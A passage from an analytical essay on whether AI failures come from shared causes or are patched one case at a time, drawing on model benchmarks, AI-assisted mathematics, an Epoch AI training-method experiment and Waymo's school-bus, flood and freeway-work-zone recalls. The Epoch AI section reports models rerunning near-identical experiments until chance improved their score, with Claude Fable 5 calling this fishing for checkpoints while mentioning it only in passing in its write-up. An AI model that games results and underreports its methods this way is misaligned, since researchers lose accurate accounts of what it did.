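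More reasoning helped with some of these errors far more than others. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its strict score on mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on questions that test vision rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. If a single defect caused both kinds of error and reasoning could repair it, both scores should have improved substantially. The simplest reading is that the model could already do the calculations but made mistakes when it reasoned too little, whereas more reasoning can't correct a count if the model has misread the picture. This is some evidence for separate causes, but it isn't conclusive. A model with one underlying weakness might be able to compensate for it in calculations by writing out each step, but have no way to do the same for an image.

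New models did improve at vision. GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score on vision questions was 90.2%, up from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable's rose from 30.5% to 62.4% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. On questions about reasoning and language, GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same as its predecessor. So the changes between versions reduced errors that more thinking couldn't. These gains may not reflect general progress, because developers may have trained their models specifically on counting and pointing. The test's categories grew out of widely shared social-media posts about models' silly mistakes, which developers can also read.

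Failures within a family of four questions were only weakly related. For the 12 best models, in 61–85% of the families with any failure, the model failed just one question and answered the other three correctly on every try. A model that lacked a general skill, such as counting overlapping objects, would be expected to fail several of the four. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score was 80.5%, close to the 77.4% expected if failures were independent.

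Yet different models often failed on the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong at least once. Models failed that variant in 78 of 108 answers, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three variants combined. It makes systems from competing companies fail, so it passes one of the tests for a shared cause. But the cause seems to be very narrow, because it doesn't affect questions that people would consider almost identical. Checking a skill on three examples therefore gives a developer little assurance about a fourth, much as Koopman would expect of edge cases.

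The ranking of models also depends on the test. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra at the unfamiliar games in the standard set-up, 79% to 70.3%, but trailed on the easy questions, 73.7% to 92.4%. Two models are too few to prove anything, but if one general ability determined both kinds of failure, the models would more likely have ranked the same on both tests.

### Problems nobody had solved

Developers can't have patched the failures in research mathematics by adding the answers, because nobody knew them. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months by AI or by people with heavy AI assistance, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with Claude's help in November 2026.

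AI's success in mathematics seems to extend beyond searching for counterexamples. In djbinder's wider list of 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results in the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share, 21%, among the 372 results that OpenAI released on one day in October.

These results are a serious problem for the strict claim that a system can handle only the types of case it has seen, but they fit the milder claim that it recombines parts it learned separately. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique in OpenAI's solutions to two problems. The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer wrote that the problems "could not be farther apart"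 and called the solutions deeply creative. The technique was already in the literature, but applying it to two such distant problems takes more than recalling an example.

However, mathematics problems are new only in a limited sense. A problem may be unlike any before it, but the rules of logic don't change, and a computer can check a finished proof, so failed attempts do little harm. OpenAI's model produced its 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a rate of 9%, and some of those results settled only special cases. If each attempt at a problem had an independent 10% chance of success, 50 attempts would produce at least one correct proof 99.5% of the time, and the checker would discard the rest. A system that has to act on its first answer can't discard its mistakes this way.

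Controlled tests of publicly available models give lower rates. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AIs 68 open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. Bloom had chosen the problems partly for their difficulty, so the rate is weak evidence about open problems in general. Because the list was fixed, the results include failures, whereas companies, as the mathematician Terence Tao has complained, tend to announce only their successes.

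### Inventing a training method

In machine-learning research, models have done worse at matching a human invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training. The benchmark was a recent human method that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access.

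GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for how much the model's method slowed training. It seems to have done this by copying earlier techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Owen's full report (2026), which the summary treats as no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. This weakens the hope that a system in difficulty will ask for help.

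The result initially seems to favour the data view, because the models failed at something absent from their training. Fable 5 did much better on a task where known ideas were enough. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had models try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. Fable 5 cut the number from 3,290 to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600. No model produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones.

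But unfamiliarity can't be the only problem in Epoch AI's experiment. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had evidently learned about the human method in training but still fell short of it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Carrying out an idea appears to be a separate difficulty when results are noisy and each trial uses a lot of resources. This may also partly explain the contrast with mathematics, where a proof either passes the check or doesn't. The experiment covered only one invention, and a different one might have suited the models better.

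### Separating progress from patching

The companies that train the models can best test whether general progress removes failures that nobody targeted. A company could train two otherwise identical models, leaving puzzles and games out of the training data of one. If both models scored close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, practice on the format would not explain the success. If the model trained without puzzles and games scored 20%, most of the gain would be closer to a very large patch than to general progress. The same comparison would work for vision, with exercises in counting and pointing left out.

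Outsiders would have to rely on secret tests. They could write several in unpublished formats, run each new model on them once, and reveal neither the questions nor the kinds of skill tested. *Humanity's First Exam* keeps 432 questions private but has published its categories and 112 examples, so developers know what to practise. If both the questions and the kinds of skill were secret, a common cause would make errors fall together from one model to the next, by more than improvement on ordinary tasks would predict. If the causes are separate, some errors would fall and others would not. The researchers would need to repeat every question within that one run, since a model can average 98% while failing the same few questions every time.

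## Is repairing cases one at a time good enough for driverless cars?

Patching has probably been good enough to make Waymo's driverless taxis safer than human drivers on average, but it hasn't stopped some dangerous mistakes from recurring. Waymo has the longest public record of patching in the open world. By its own analysis, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet three times in 2026, Waymo patched a problem that had sent its cars into closed freeway lanes, and each time the cars did it again. In November, California barred them from its freeways.

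### School buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and must stay stopped until the signals end. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A recall of this kind is usually a software update, and Waymo had finished installing this one about three weeks before it filed the report.

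The software had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The rule caused no known trouble at school buses until a new release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes moved because the software calculated that it was in the bus's way. This could happen in an ordinary scene, because the change had brought two reasonable rules into conflict.

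Waymo knew of 12 police citations for this fault between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA estimated at the time that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so there was about one citation per 1.2 million miles. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would take about 90 years to drive that far, while the fleet took four days. A mistake can be very rare per mile and still happen almost every week across a large fleet.

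The update made the cars prioritize staying stopped for the bus over getting out of its way. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November, but the violations continued. In a complaint quoted by School Bus Fleet, the Austin school district said five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which said the updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may not have received the update yet. By late January the district had counted 23 violations, according to Education Week (2026), and Talk1370, an Austin radio station, reported another on 25 March. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after Waymo finished the update.

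At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January a car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes the exchange. The violation would have looked like the same mistake to an outside observer, but correcting the priority rule could not have prevented it.

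Five other vehicles also passed that bus. Austin's schools reported thousands of such violations during the school year, and officials said human drivers committed the vast majority, according to School Bus Fleet. This doesn't show that Waymo's cars did better, since there are far more human drivers. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses each group encountered.

### A flooded road

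On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The failure was in how the car responded to the water, so a better detector of unfamiliar situations would not have helped.

On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of floods on faster roads. This patch keeps the cars away from likely floods, but a car that met an unexpected one, for example from a burst water main, could still make the same mistake. Waymo filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles in May and was developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report.

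### Freeway work zones

The work-zone failures are a better test of patching because Waymo repaired the problem several times and then returned to the same kind of road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the spring incidents. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the autumn figures from a later filing.

| Date (2026) | What the cars did | What followed |
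|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Freeway driving restricted again, then a recall and new software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes | A software update on 6 November |
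| 9 November | Three entered coned-off freeway lanes | California's ban, then a pause on all US freeways |

In its June report, Waymo attributes the spring incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closures. For the Bay Area, Waymo lists both causes without saying which applied to which car. One passenger there told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a lane merge.

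The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all those able to drive on freeways without a human driver. The new software was meant to recognise work zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it planned around scheduled closures and made more remote help available. It started installing the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The return was still under way when *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported on it in late July.

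Eight more incidents followed the repair, and on 6 November Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before they blocked it (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

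California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. A spokesperson told KQED that the incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five areas where it had done so. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On 19 November Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles for the closed lanes. At the end of the month, its only remedy was to keep the vehicles off freeways.

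Waymo filed another recall on the same day, for a different fault. A car had followed a police officer's directions at a junction, then something blocked its view of the officer and a collision followed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had already completed an update to fix the fault on 6 November. A missing world model is a plausible explanation, because a driver who understands the scene knows that the hidden officer is still there and that the last instruction still applies. But the published description is too short to rule out a simpler fault.

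The recalls also happen to test whether one repair carries over to similar failures. In November 2025 Waymo corrected a case in which the software ranked keeping out of a school bus's way above staying stopped. Six months later, by Waymo's account, the software may have ranked other freeway hazards above a work zone. If both errors came from one faulty general method for ranking goals, the school-bus update did not repair it. If engineers or training set each ranking separately, there was no single fault to repair, and engineers would have to find the next wrong ranking in the same way. Waymo hasn't published enough about its software to show which is true.

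### How the average can still be good

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. According to Rivers, the company puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%. Both figures come from Waymo's own analyses and depend on how well it chose the human drivers for comparison. Even so, the figures would have to overstate the benefit greatly for the cars to be no safer than people.

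Crash statistics and recalls measure different things. A car that enters a closed lane or passes a school bus without hitting anything adds nothing to the number of crashes. The injuries to expect from one kind of failure are

number of failures × chance that each one injures someone.

If comparable human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 in 270 million miles. Waymo's cars, with 82% fewer, would have about 194. The reports describe 24 entries into closed freeway lanes in 2026, 13 in spring and 11 in autumn. If one in ten such entries caused an injury crash, they would add 2.4 crashes, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 81.8%. The average would therefore be almost the same whether or not the work-zone problem was repaired.

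That is a reason not to judge the repairs by the average. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the 11 autumn entries, but that is a small sample. If each entry had a 24% chance of injuring someone, 11 in a row without an injury would still happen about 5% of the time. The danger also falls on particular people, such as road workers, who get little protection from the fact that the cars rarely rear-end anyone.

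The average is even less informative about deaths. Traffic in the United States kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles of ordinary driving would include about three deaths. A collision that killed several workers would count as a single injury crash, but it could completely change the comparison of deaths.

Some of the harm that does appear in the statistics comes from familiar dangers, such as children running into the road. In January a Waymo car struck a student near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The student had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road between two vehicles. The Waymo car was going 17 miles per hour when it braked, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. Better braking and more caution near schools could therefore prevent more injuries than many separate repairs for unusual scenes.

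### When thousands of cars share a driver

Human drivers make many of their mistakes independently. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a flaw that causes one car to make a mistake is likely to affect other cars in the same place. The average number of mistakes doesn't show how clustered they are.

Suppose ten cars approach the same closed ramp in one night, and each has a 2% chance of entering it. If the drivers are independent, one car entering doesn't make the others more likely to enter. If all ten cars run the same software, then in the extreme case there is a 2% chance that the software misreads the ramp and all ten enter.

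| | Ten independent drivers | Ten cars with one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that enter | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one enters | 18% | 2% |
| Chance that seven or more enter | about 1 in 7 billion | 2% |

The shared flaw causes trouble on fewer nights, but the trouble is much worse. A construction crew might avoid one car and be hit by the fourth. Real fleets fall between the two extremes, because cars reach a closure in different lanes and at different times.

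The incidents came in clusters: five cars in Phoenix on 19 April, seven in the Bay Area on 18 May and three near Burlingame on 9 November. Shared software is the most likely reason, but badly placed cones could mislead several human drivers in a row. People also influence each other, and the drivers of the five other vehicles that passed the school bus in Austin may have done so.

Software updates also link cars to one another. The school-bus fault reached 3,067 vehicles within weeks because they all received the same update. No single event makes thousands of human drivers start making the same mistake around school buses. A company can reduce this risk by releasing an update to a few cars first, but only if the fault shows up before the rest receive it. At one citation per 1.2 million miles, a trial of 100,000 miles would probably not have revealed the fault.

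Shared software also makes repairs fast. Waymo applied its flood restrictions on the day of the incident and installed the June software in every affected car within two weeks. Nobody could retrain thousands of human drivers that quickly. This speed helps when engineers find a flaw early and know how to repair it. They found the work-zone flaw early, but their repairs didn't work well enough.

### Simulated rare events

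Waiting for every rare event in the long tail to happen on the road takes too long, so driverless-car companies also simulate such events. Engineers can alter a recorded drive, for instance by moving cones or adding a lorry that hides a sign, and then check what the software does. Newer simulators generate whole scenes. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo described in February 2026, produces artificial camera and lidar data for scenes as unlikely as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

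Waymo presented this to show what the simulator can generate, not to measure how many failures it prevents. Mobileye's account of its own tool for finding and generating difficult scenes includes no such measurement either. The work-zone failures all came after Waymo announced the simulator, so it did not prevent them. It may still have caught other failures, but nobody outside Waymo knows how many.

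A simulator can test only the variations that a person or program generates. Suppose 95% of real closures resemble the simulated ones and 5% don't, perhaps because the crew used barrels instead of cones or left a gap for its own lorries. If the car never enters closures of the first kind but enters one in 50 of the second, it will enter one in 1,000 overall (0.05 × 0.02). Simulating a million more closures of the first kind would not lower that rate. To lower it, engineers would have to learn how the other 5% differ, which usually means studying real failures.

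Companies also have to show that success in simulation predicts success on the road. Waymo validated the school-bus update before installing it, but violations continued. One involved a remote assistant's wrong answer, an error that a test of the driving software alone would have missed.

### Models that reason about a scene

Another approach is to train the car's software to interpret unusual scenes. Developers combine a driving system with a model trained on text, pictures and driving, and train it to describe the situation and the reasons for an action before planning a path. A car might then infer from a row of cones, a parked lorry and two people in bright vests that a lane is closed, even if it has never encountered that arrangement. If this works, it would be closer to repairing a shared cause of failures than to adding another patch.

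The published evidence is modest. Nvidia, which sells chips and software for driverless cars, reported in 2025 that its Alpamayo-R1 model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that didn't reason. This company-reported improvement was on selected hard scenes and doesn't show that the model would avoid rare mistakes over millions of miles.

Reasoning might help with one of Waymo's two causes. A car that has detected the cones but ranks another hazard higher might correct itself by working through the consequences of each choice. Reasoning wouldn't help if the car hadn't recognised the closure. This fits tests of general models, in which more reasoning greatly improved one model's answers about rules and calculations but hardly improved its reading of pictures. Reasoning also takes time, and a car at freeway speed covers about 30 metres every second.

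A model's written explanation of its decision could help engineers find the cause of a failure, but they would need to check that the explanation matched what actually caused the decision. Otherwise they might fix the wrong fault and leave the real one in place.

### Remote help

Remote assistance already works on the road, and it probably prevents many failures that never become news. But it adds a person who can make mistakes and may see less than the car does. In the Austin case the car recognised that it needed help, which Koopman considers the hardest part, but then accepted a wrong answer while the bus still had its stop arms out. A safer design would have the car wait and ask someone else when a "no" conflicts with its own cameras. In 2026 a Senate investigation also raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote assistants, according to School Bus Fleet.

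Remote help also works less well when many cars need it at the same time. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights in much of San Francisco. Waymo's software can treat a dark light as a junction where everyone stops, but the company said many cars first sent requests for confirmation to remote staff. Each request was reasonable on its own, but together they created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. A company that plans its staffing around an average day will have too few people when the whole fleet needs help.

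### What a record of successful patching would look like

Patching is good enough if failures become rarer after each round of repairs and eventually reach a level that society accepts. The number of incidents alone can't show this. Waymo's reports describe 13 work-zone incidents in 38 days of spring and 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days of autumn. If the cars approached the same number of closures in both periods, the repairs achieved little. If they approached three times as many in autumn, the rate per closure fell by 72%. Waymo's June report doesn't include the number of closures its cars handled correctly. A useful public record would include the equivalent number for every kind of failure that led to a recall.

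It would also have to cover enough driving after each repair. If the eight incidents before 6 November were separate events, Waymo's cars mishandled closed lanes on nine occasions in 40 days. At that rate, and if the occasions were independent, a useless repair would still be followed by three days without an incident about half the time. Two weeks of normal freeway driving without an incident would be fair evidence of some improvement, because that would follow a useless repair only 4% of the time. Evidence that the rate had fallen by 90% would take about 19 weeks without an incident.

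Banning driverless cars from freeways prevents more failures there, but it also prevents the driving that would show whether a repair works. California requires Waymo to prove that its cars can respond safely to work zones and emergency vehicles before they return, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), but the order also rules out testing on the state's freeways. Waymo will need evidence from test tracks, simulations or other states, and none of these reproduces Bay Area traffic exactly.

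New kinds of failure should also appear less often per mile. Waymo filed five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, two of them for cars entering closed freeway lanes or work zones. Five is too few to show a trend, and recall counts can make a company that reports its faults promptly look worse than one that doesn't. Claims Journal has cited reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 vehicles. If each car drives as much as it does now, the failure rate per mile must fall by about 78% to keep the number of failures constant.

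Finally, repairs have to keep working in new cities and after software updates. The school-bus fault arrived in a routine release, so convincing evidence would show that old failures don't return over several releases. School buses are the most encouraging case so far. Waymo says it has received no citations for passing them since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). But part of that period was the summer holiday, and police don't see every violation. Two school districts had also asked Waymo not to offer rides when children travel to and from school, and if it complied, its cars would have met fewer buses. A full school year of normal service, with a count of the buses the cars stopped for, would be much better evidence that the repair has worked.
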